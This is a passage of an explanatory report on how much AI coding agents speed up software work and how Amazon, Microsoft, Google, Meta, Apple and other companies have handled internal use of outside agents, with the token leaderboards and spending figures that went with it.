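| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

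A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals from the second trial include the possibility of no effect, so they aren't enough on their own to show that AI helped.

METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

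A study can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long jobs, the researchers measure a drop from 40 hours to 36, a saving of 10%.

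Agents also made time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour has to decide which task that hour belongs to. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing developers and tasks and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, but nobody can check them against tasks that developers never submitted. METR calls its data only very weak evidence for how much the speedup has grown.

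### What agents can do without help

METR also measures the length of tasks a model can finish by itself, based on how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were still improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

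A long horizon doesn't translate directly into saved time. Suppose an engineer gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours, and the agent succeeds at five. The engineer spends two hours checking each result, then does the five failed tasks by hand. The work takes 120 hours instead of 200, a saving of 40%, although the agent completed half the tasks. If checking took ten hours per task, the agent would save no time.

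Checking is quick when a test can do it, and the models are best at such tasks. Newsroom America reports that they did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Much of a senior engineer's job, such as deciding whether a feature is worth building, is closer to the tasks that need judgment.

The tasks that companies give to agents may also be messier than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of task that agents could complete at an 80% success rate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of figures could be right, because METR and the companies measured different work, but the internal ones are more relevant to an employer planning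 a project.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at a large AI developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The estimate measures how quickly the models improve, so it doesn't show that each engineer's output has doubled. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

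### The rollout at Microsoft

Microsoft's rollout resembles Amazon's more closely than any of the trials does. Its engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors, including a version that worked as an agent. In early 2026, many of them started using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent. The 24% is therefore an estimate of what terminal agents added to the AI tools engineers already had.

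Murphy-Hill and colleagues selected engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had recently been merging code. They estimated what these engineers would have done without the agents from the daily output of coworkers who never used either one. They based the estimate on how the two groups' output had moved together over 461 earlier days. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than estimated, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

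This method removes the effects of holidays and anything else that affected everyone, but not the effects of events that affected only the adopters, such as a big product launch that spring. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, so the method did not produce an effect where there should have been none. But keen engineers who tried the agents in the first week of January may have changed other habits at the same time, and an October test can't detect that.

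The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. These figures probably overstate the agents' contribution. An engineer who spends a week in planning meetings, for example, will use no agent and merge very little because they are writing little code. The researchers therefore treat this result as an association.

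Among Microsoft engineers who used only one of the two tools, those with Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and those with Claude Code merged 11.4% more. The intervals are narrow and far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working because Microsoft owns GitHub. If engineers gave Claude Code bigger jobs, they could also have produced fewer but larger pull requests. All three researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that it has an interest in the result.

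If a company's own tool fits its systems better, that would support Amazon's case for Kiro. But the comparison included neither Kiro nor Codex, and pull request counts are a poor way to choose between agents when engineers may be giving them different jobs. Amazon's engineers also had a terminal version of Kiro before May, so a second terminal agent may have helped them less than the first helped engineers at Microsoft.

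### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code, with no limit on tokens.

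The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so the researchers used the developers' different starting dates to separate out the effect of AI. For example, if developers who start using AI go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (a 50% increase), while those whose use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24 (a 20% increase), the estimated gain from AI is 25%, because 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25.

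On this basis, the researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Only about 12% came when the developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. This growth may reflect people gradually learning what to delegate and how to check it. A simpler explanation is that productive developers produce more of everything, including AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers reasonably argue that these methods miss gains that grow over time, but the range of plausible effects is still wide.

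There is little sign that developers gamed the target by splitting their changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. Over 21 working days, $856 is about $41 a day, several times the $4.54 to $11.26 estimated earlier for an ordinary day of agent use with caching. If a developer costs $15,000 a month to employ, the April spending adds less than 6% to that, so even a 12% gain would cover it, provided the additional pull requests are as useful as the others.

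The age of the code mattered more than the developer's seniority. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimated gain was 12%, and the true effect could be zero. Old code often depends on unwritten decisions that an agent can't look up, but the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference. Amazon has a lot of old code, so its average gain may be smaller than the gain at the company studied. That company was also unusually favourable to AI, and the researchers suggest treating their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

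### Review and code quality

The developers in that company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
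| Given a written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

By the end, nearly a third of the company's pull requests had no human review. An approval without comment can mean the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked at it. Amazon should take this seriously because it made peer review part of its response to the Cost Explorer outage, and reviewers offer less protection if agents have doubled the amount they have to read.

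The obvious signs of bad code did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes cleared up old faults that nobody had had time for or faults that agents had just introduced. Their measures also miss outages and code that works now but will be hard to change in three years.

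Other research on quality is mixed. Some of the same researchers had studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found that the code became more complex over the long term. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that the gain in speed in those projects faded in the second month and was gone by the third, whereas Microsoft's lasted through the four months they observed. They suggest that agents had improved since the Cursor study, and that the average gain in that study fell as less enthusiastic developers joined in. But a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found that developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than other code. Four months at Microsoft is too short to settle whether agents harm quality, since complicated code often slows engineers only when they come back to change it.

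### Why faster coding may not speed up delivery much

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, and the engineers spend 30 of them writing code. The other 70 go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If an agent makes coding twice as fast, the 30 days become 15 and the project takes 85 days, only 15% less than before.

More generally, if coding takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* times as long as before. If *p* is 0.3, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would still leave 70 of the 100 days. The saving can be smaller than the formula suggests. If review takes 20 of those 70 days, and larger changes make it take 50% longer, the saving falls from 15 days to five.

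Agents can also shorten the other steps, for example by writing tests or finding the cause of a fault. Engineers can start another feature while colleagues review their code, so a team may merge many more pull requests even though each feature reaches customers only slightly sooner. That would suit a company that wants more features, but not one that urgently needs a particular feature.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates of output after a developer had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

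| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the user. Lines of code rose seventeenfold while releases rose 30%, so a manager who looked only at lines of code would overestimate the gain in productivity. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. The researchers tried to limit this problem by requiring each matched developer to be active on the same date, and they found no difference in trends before adoption. Some of the increase in the early stages could still come from the developers' plans rather than the tools. It is harder to explain why the gain shrinks that way, since a busy project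 should also lead to releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort in the next stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. At zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At higher values, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, give code and human effort equal weight in the standard formula for combining them:

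Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because the people in the next stage can handle only so much. A small increase in their capacity may be worth more than a better agent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

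More releases don't guarantee more use, either. The researchers also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Customers may have thought the additional apps were poor, or may not have come across them.

Amazon's results could differ, because the data exclude most software that companies build for internal use. Many Amazon teams can release a small program by themselves, so the release step may delay them less than it delays an open-source project. They may lose more time earlier, for instance when one team waits for another to approve a change to a shared system.

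### Velocity Labs and Amazon's other fast projects

Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Velocity Labs, a team inside AWS that had not been publicly known, had an idea for an open-source AI model and publicly released the model within a week. This is good evidence that a team at a company of Amazon's size can work that quickly, and that the company's reviews and approvals need not take months.

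The Velocity Labs story can't show how much agents speed up an ordinary project, because people tell stories about the projects that went unusually well. Suppose Amazon has 2,000 projects under way and agents make no difference to any of them. If one in 100 still finishes in a fifth of the expected time, perhaps because the job was simpler than it looked, Amazon will have 20 remarkable successes to report. To estimate what the agents contributed at Velocity Labs, Amazon would have to know how long the same people would have taken without them. The team was also building something new, and He and colleagues found the largest gains in new code.

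The rebuilding project that Garman described at re:Invent in 2025 has the same weakness in a more extreme form. It was expected to take 30 developers 18 months, or 540 months of work. Six people did it in 76 days, or about 15 months of work, which is one thirty-sixth of the estimate. Microsoft's 24% is much smaller. Both figures could be accurate, since Garman's is a favourite example and Microsoft's is an average over many engineers, but Garman's also depends on the original estimate. If the old way would really have taken 30 people nine months, the project needed one eighteenth of the usual labour.

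AWS Emulator, which Goldberg says agents wrote in full, was probably unusually well suited to them. Agents can send the same request to the emulator and to the real AWS and compare the answers, so they can find many of their own mistakes. An engineer redesigning a confusing checkout page has no correct version to compare the new one with. According to RedMonk, Greenamyre, the AWS product manager, considers making work checkable in this way the most important step a team can take to benefit from agents.

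Greenamyre also described Amazon's results more usefully than any of the success stories did. He said that some teams, both inside Amazon and among its customers, get a "massive speed up" from AI, while others get marginal benefits or almost none. The same person can get all three results on different tasks, which makes it hard to predict how long a new job will take. AWS sponsored the interview, so he had little reason to play down the gains.

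He gave no numbers, but such uneven gains can still produce a respectable average. If five of 100 equal teams become five times as productive, 45 improve by 20%, and 50 don't improve, total output rises by 29%, slightly above the Microsoft estimate. The five teams account for more than two thirds of that increase. Amazon could find out whether its gains are spread this way by recording an estimate for every project that starts in a given month, then publishing how all of them turned out, including those it abandoned. Its October statement that AI use correlates with results doesn't provide that information, and neither does the example of a model released in under a week.

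## How have other large companies handled outside coding agents?

Microsoft and Meta let large numbers of their staff use Claude Code in early 2026, then steered many of them back to in-house tools. Google barred most of its engineers from outside agents. In September it let them use one of Anthropic's models, but inside Google's own coding tool. Apple reportedly runs Claude on its own servers and has not published a policy. Amazon loosened its rules in the same month Microsoft began tightening its own, and went further than Google by allowing the outside agents themselves. Companies that mainly buy agents rather than build them have less reason to care whose tool an engineer uses, and their known rules mostly concern spending.

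### Microsoft

Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot and makes the VS Code editor, gave thousands of employees access to a competing tool, Claude Code, in December 2025, according to The Decoder. In early 2026 it asked engineers to test Claude Code alongside Copilot and share feedback, according to the news site Telecomlive.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who produced the 24% estimate from this rollout, found that first use of the new agents spread mainly through engineers' social networks. Whether engineers then kept using an agent depended more on how much they coded than on demographics. The researchers advise companies to treat visible use by colleagues as central to a rollout. An approval rule like Amazon's before May could therefore hold back more engineers than just those refused, because each refusal also left a team without a colleague to copy.

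In May 2026 Microsoft planned to cancel most of its internal Claude Code licences and move developers to Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, according to The Decoder, which cited The Verge. The change affected the Experiences and Devices division, which makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface and was due to stop using Claude Code by late June. Microsoft's official reason was consolidation. Sources said that saving money before the financial year ended was a major motive, and the deadline fits, since Microsoft's year ends on 30 June. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular inside the company, so engineers' preferences don't explain the decision.

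Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, treated the cancellation as a sign of a wider problem, and the article's headline says that AI costs more than human employees. The cancellation doesn't show that, because Microsoft was moving its developers to another coding agent, which also costs money to run, rather than replacing the agent with people.

By October Microsoft was cutting its use of Claude more widely. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that both companies were trying to get their employees to use Claude less. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reported that Microsoft had lowered its projected 2026 spending on Anthropic's technology for internal use by a third, from $1 billion. That sum covers Claude Code, Claude models inside Copilot and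 Anthropic's Mythos model, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from engineers giving up Claude Code.

Microsoft's cloud and AI group also lowered its monthly limit on AI spending per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI*. The new limit would affect few engineers. It allows about $476 a day over 21 working days, more than 40 times the $11.26 estimated earlier for a day of ten long jobs with caching. The hypothetical engineer with 50 agents, at $563 a day, would go slightly over it. The old limit would have let one employee spend more than eight times as much as that engineer.

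A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was directing staff to Copilot but that engineers could still pick other models. But an engineer can select Claude inside Copilot and still have lost Claude Code's harness. Microsoft gets engineers' feedback on Copilot whichever model they pick.

Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, that Microsoft's chief executive said Claude Code had caught the company off guard and that the traditional code editor had faded within six months of Claude Code's arrival. Nadella had little reason to exaggerate, because Microsoft sells the most popular such editor.

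On 1 December Microsoft published a guide showing customers how to run Claude Code with a Claude model on Foundry, its counterpart to Amazon's Bedrock. Its salespeople may now face the question that Amazon's engineers predicted in February: why should customers use a tool that the seller discourages its own staff from using?

### Google

Google was stricter than Amazon for most of 2026. In January it permitted Claude Code only for open-source projects, according to Storyboard18's report on Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer who had given the agent a short description of a problem without confidential details. Claude Code produced a working prototype that closely matched design patterns Google had spent months validating. Dogan called the result a "toy version" that needed more work, but also "shocking". She already knew which problem was worth describing, and working that out can take a large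 share of those months, so her example is better evidence of how fast the agent could build something than of how fast it could have replaced the whole effort.

In April, The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reported that Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns. Employees could request an exception if they showed a business case. Some teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were using Claude Code, including people working on Google's own Gemini models.

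The DeepMind exception weakens the security explanation. Gemini's code and methods are among Google's most valuable secrets, so if Google could protect them well enough to allow Claude Code at DeepMind, it could presumably have protected the code of an engineer working on Google Maps. Google may have decided that the benefit justified the risk only in a few places, or that a small number of users was easier to supervise.

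Google had another reason to keep engineers on its own tools. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that internal use had been "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, argued that a company that wins at coding this year gets the data it needs to build a better model next year. Amazon also wanted its engineers' feedback on Kiro, but Google stood to improve its models as well as its tools.

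The unequal access to Claude caused trouble at Google. The company was pressing employees to use AI and counting their use in performance reviews, but engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into limits on computing power. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) reports that somebody proposed taking Claude away from everyone to end the inequality, and that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave. Google also had half a dozen coding tools of its own under different names, and in April it was merging the internal ones under Antigravity, a coding platform it had launched the year before.

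Google widened access to Claude Opus 5 for internal coding in mid-September, according to Abdullahi's *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (2026). 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, adds that all engineers could use the model through Antigravity, up to a personal quota. A spokesperson said that Gemini remained the main model for internal development and that outside models were for specialised uses. Google's latest model, Flash 3.8, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding, and some employees were frustrated with Gemini's limits.

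This change was smaller than Amazon's in May. Google's engineers got an Anthropic model inside a Google harness, which is roughly what Amazon's engineers had in Kiro from 2025. The reports don't mention Google lifting its ban on Claude Code or allowing Codex. Google had announced plans earlier in the year to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, but its financial interest in the company evidently didn't lead it to give engineers wider access to outside tools.

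### Meta

Meta tried to reduce its employees' use of Claude Code, which was the company's most popular AI tool earlier in 2026. About 60,000 employees used it then, but by October the number had fallen to about 30,000. Kanchwala writes that Meta achieved this mostly by nudging staff towards Muse Code, its competitor to Claude Code, and MetaCode, a tool it built only for internal use.

Meta had roughly 85,000 employees in April, so 60,000 users would be about 70% of the company, and many of them must have been people who don't write software for a living. The number of users may have dropped later partly because such people lost interest, or because of the job cuts Meta was preparing in the spring. Still, if Meta had wanted to ban Claude Code, it would hardly have 30,000 people using it in October.

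Kanchwala's account doesn't include Meta's own explanation, but cost is a likely reason. Meta had been on track to spend billions of dollars on AI tools in 2026. Amazon is in a different position on cost because it sells Claude through its cloud and runs the model for its staff on its own machines.

### Claudeonomics

Some of Meta's use was waste. A Meta employee independently built "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that ranked staff by how many tokens they used (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who did not include the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Users could earn titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

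Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Orosz estimated the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps something over $100 million with a discount. The $900 million estimate is probably far too high. It works out at about $15 per million tokens, which was Claude Sonnet's list price for output when Claude Code launched. Most of the tokens agents use are input, which was priced at a fifth of that. With the same mix of tokens as in the earlier forty-round job, Meta's usage would cost about $188 million without caching and $34 million with it. More expensive models would raise both figures.

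The top user used 281 billion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. If that was the total for the 30 days, it equals about 4,800 forty-round jobs a day, far more than anyone could check. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Others had agents make meaningless changes to code or set up transcription bots, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026).

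Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people near the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which anyone could see by looking up their prompts. One also said that careless AI-written code appeared to have caused some serious incidents. This accusation is more direct than anything Amazon has acknowledged about its own failures, but it comes from one unnamed developer who was partly guessing at a colleague's thinking.

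The Information revealed the leaderboard on Monday 6 April, and it was gone by Wednesday. Orosz wrote that Meta had removed it after a backlash on social media, but a Meta spokesperson said the employee who made it had chosen to take it down. Amazon's KiroRank stayed up for another seven weeks.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy spending. Roytburg quotes him as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. If that is right, the engineer costs twice as much, but each piece of work costs 60% to 80% less. If another employee spends the equivalent of their salary on idle agents and produces no more than before, each piece of work costs twice as much. Bosworth's rule of "no limit" is therefore sensible only if managers can tell which employees produce enough extra work to justify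 the spending.

One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta's hidden purpose for the leaderboard was to increase AI use and so collect more records of agents at work, which it could use to train its next coding model. This theory would explain why Meta tolerated the expense, but an employee built the leaderboard, and agents that make pointless changes produce poor training examples.

Microsoft has had a similar dashboard since January. Orosz found that the top five included some of its most senior engineers, although people at that level had generally written little code before. He also found vice presidents in the top 20 who spent most of the day in meetings. Agents may have let them write software again between meetings. A newer engineer admitted to inflating token use to avoid looking not committed enough to AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered,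 which took ten times as long as reading it, and had the AI build throwaway prototypes.

### Apple

Apple has not published rules on coding agents, so what is known comes from leaks and one mistake. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Anthropic for Claude-Powered AI Coding Platform* (May 2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple was slowly giving employees a version of Xcode, its program for writing apps, with Claude Sonnet built in. Apple had at first hesitated to use AI to write software for its customers, but changed its mind as the models improved.

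In January 2026, Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman said in an interview that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point." According to 9to5Mac, he also said that Anthropic powers many of Apple's internal tools and that Apple has custom versions of Claude on its own servers. TechSpot points out that this would let Apple use the models without exposing unreleased products to an outside provider's systems. Amazon's Bedrock requirement has a similar effect, but Amazon also sells access to Bedrock, while Apple would run Claude only for itself.

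In the spring, Apple mistakenly left CLAUDE.md files in version 5.13 of its Support app, according to posts collected in *Claude at Apple* (2026). These files hold standing instructions for Claude Code and have no use in a finished app. BeInCrypto's *Apple Is Using Claude Inside the Company Workflow, Leaked Documents Show* credits the discovery to the analyst Aaron Perris.

The files are good evidence that somebody working on the Support app used Claude Code. They don't show how many other Apple teams use it, whether those teams need approval, or whether that person's prompts went to Apple's servers or Anthropic's. The tool also brings a small risk, because engineers may accidentally ship the internal instructions they write for it with the product. If the instructions in these files had described an unannounced feature, Apple would have published that too.

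Apple doesn't fit neatly into either group. It makes Xcode, the main tool for writing iPhone apps, but has connected it to Claude for outside developers too. An Apple engineer who uses Claude Code therefore does less harm to Apple's sales pitch than an Amazon engineer who prefers Claude Code to Kiro does to Amazon's.

### Companies that mainly buy their agents

Salesforce, which sells business software, gave its engineers both Claude Code and Cursor and told them to spend money on the tools. An engineer there told Orosz in April that a small program on staff computers showed each person's spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to a monthly minimum of $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. The monthly maximums were $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had just removed them.

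The Claude Code figures are close to the cost of ordinary use. By the earlier estimate, ten twenty-round jobs a day cost $4.54 with caching, or about $95 over 21 working days. Ten forty-round jobs a day come to about $236 over the same period. An engineer who used Claude Code steadily would easily reach the minimum. The minimum for Cursor is harder to justify, because someone who did all their work well in Claude Code would still have to use $70 worth of a second agent.

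Salesforce also let staff look up any colleague's spending, and many developers used this to aim slightly above average. Some developers asked an agent to build something unrelated to their jobs. Aiming above average pushes spending up even if nobody has more work to do. If average spending were $200 a month and every engineer spent 5% more than the previous month's average, it would reach about $359 after a year.

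Shopify, which provides software for online shops, had more success with the same idea. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when many engineers had yet to try the tools, and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looks into why the heaviest users spend so much, for example $1,000 a month on Cursor, so an engineer running pointless jobs would have to explain them to him. He told Orosz that he learns more from seeing who has the highest cost per token, because those people have often been doing unusually deep work.

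Shopify also cuts off an engineer's access when their spending jumps within a day, though the engineer can restore it if the spending was deliberate. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. They might not have caught Amazon's $1.8 million matching project, which Amazon took five months to notice, because they are based on individual engineers' spending and Amazon spent the money on an automated program.

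Buyers also have less control over prices than companies with their own agents. Orosz reported in May that GitHub would start charging business customers for Copilot by the token, which would make their bills even harder to predict. Kanchwala, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that only 11% of nearly 400 businesses surveyed could accurately predict their AI spending.

The Ramp AI Index, which a corporate card company compiles from its customers' spending, found that 43.5% of American businesses were paying Anthropic for subscriptions or tokens in July 2026. This is a rough measure of how widely businesses use Anthropic's products. It includes chatbots as well as coding agents, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of all businesses. It may also miss companies that get Claude through a cloud provider such as AWS, because they pay the provider instead.

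According to the index, the top 1% of businesses by AI spending spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, while the median business spent $11.95. Salesforce's minimum of $170 for each engineer was about 14 times the median business's figure. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are even less like an ordinary employer, so their disputes over which agent to allow are a poor guide to companies that have barely started paying for one.

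### How Amazon compares

The table gives the latest known position at each company.

| Company | Own coding tool sold | Outside tools or models allowed | Approval needed | Where inference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Kiro | Claude Code and Codex | No, since May 2026 | Amazon Bedrock |
| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | Other models; far fewer Claude Code licences in at least one division | Not reported | Not reported |
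| Google | Antigravity and others | Claude Opus 5 inside Antigravity | Not for Opus 5, within a quota; in April, exceptions for outside agents needed a business case | Not reported |
| Meta | Muse Code | Claude Code, though Meta steers staff elsewhere | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apple | Xcode, which connects to Claude | Claude; at least some use of Claude Code | Not reported | Reportedly Apple's own servers |
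| Salesforce | No general rival to Claude Code | Claude Code and Cursor | No, including to exceed the spending limit | Not reported |
| Shopify | No general rival to Claude Code | Cursor, among others | Only to resume after a sudden rise in spending | Not reported |

Until May, Amazon handled outside coding agents much as Microsoft, Google and Meta did. Each company made its own coding tool and wanted its engineers to use it. Amazon's approval process for production code resembled Google's exceptions, and engineers at both companies complained that the rules kept them from better tools. Employees at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce also gamed their token counts in similar ways.

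Since May, Amazon has been unusual in offering two competitors' agents to all its corporate staff while still recommending its own. Microsoft and Google are more willing to allow an outside model than an outside harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. Amazon already allowed Anthropic's models in Kiro before it allowed Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. It is also the only one of these companies known to require outside agents to use a cloud service it sells to customers.

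Amazon sells Claude through its cloud, but that can't fully explain why it was more open, because Microsoft and Google do too. A better explanation may be that Amazon had less to gain than Google from keeping its engineers off Claude Code. When a Google engineer switches from Claude to Gemini, Google pays Anthropic less and gets more data for its own model. When an Amazon engineer switched from Claude Code to Kiro in May, the work probably still went to a Claude model, so Amazon got feedback on its harness but saved little on the model.
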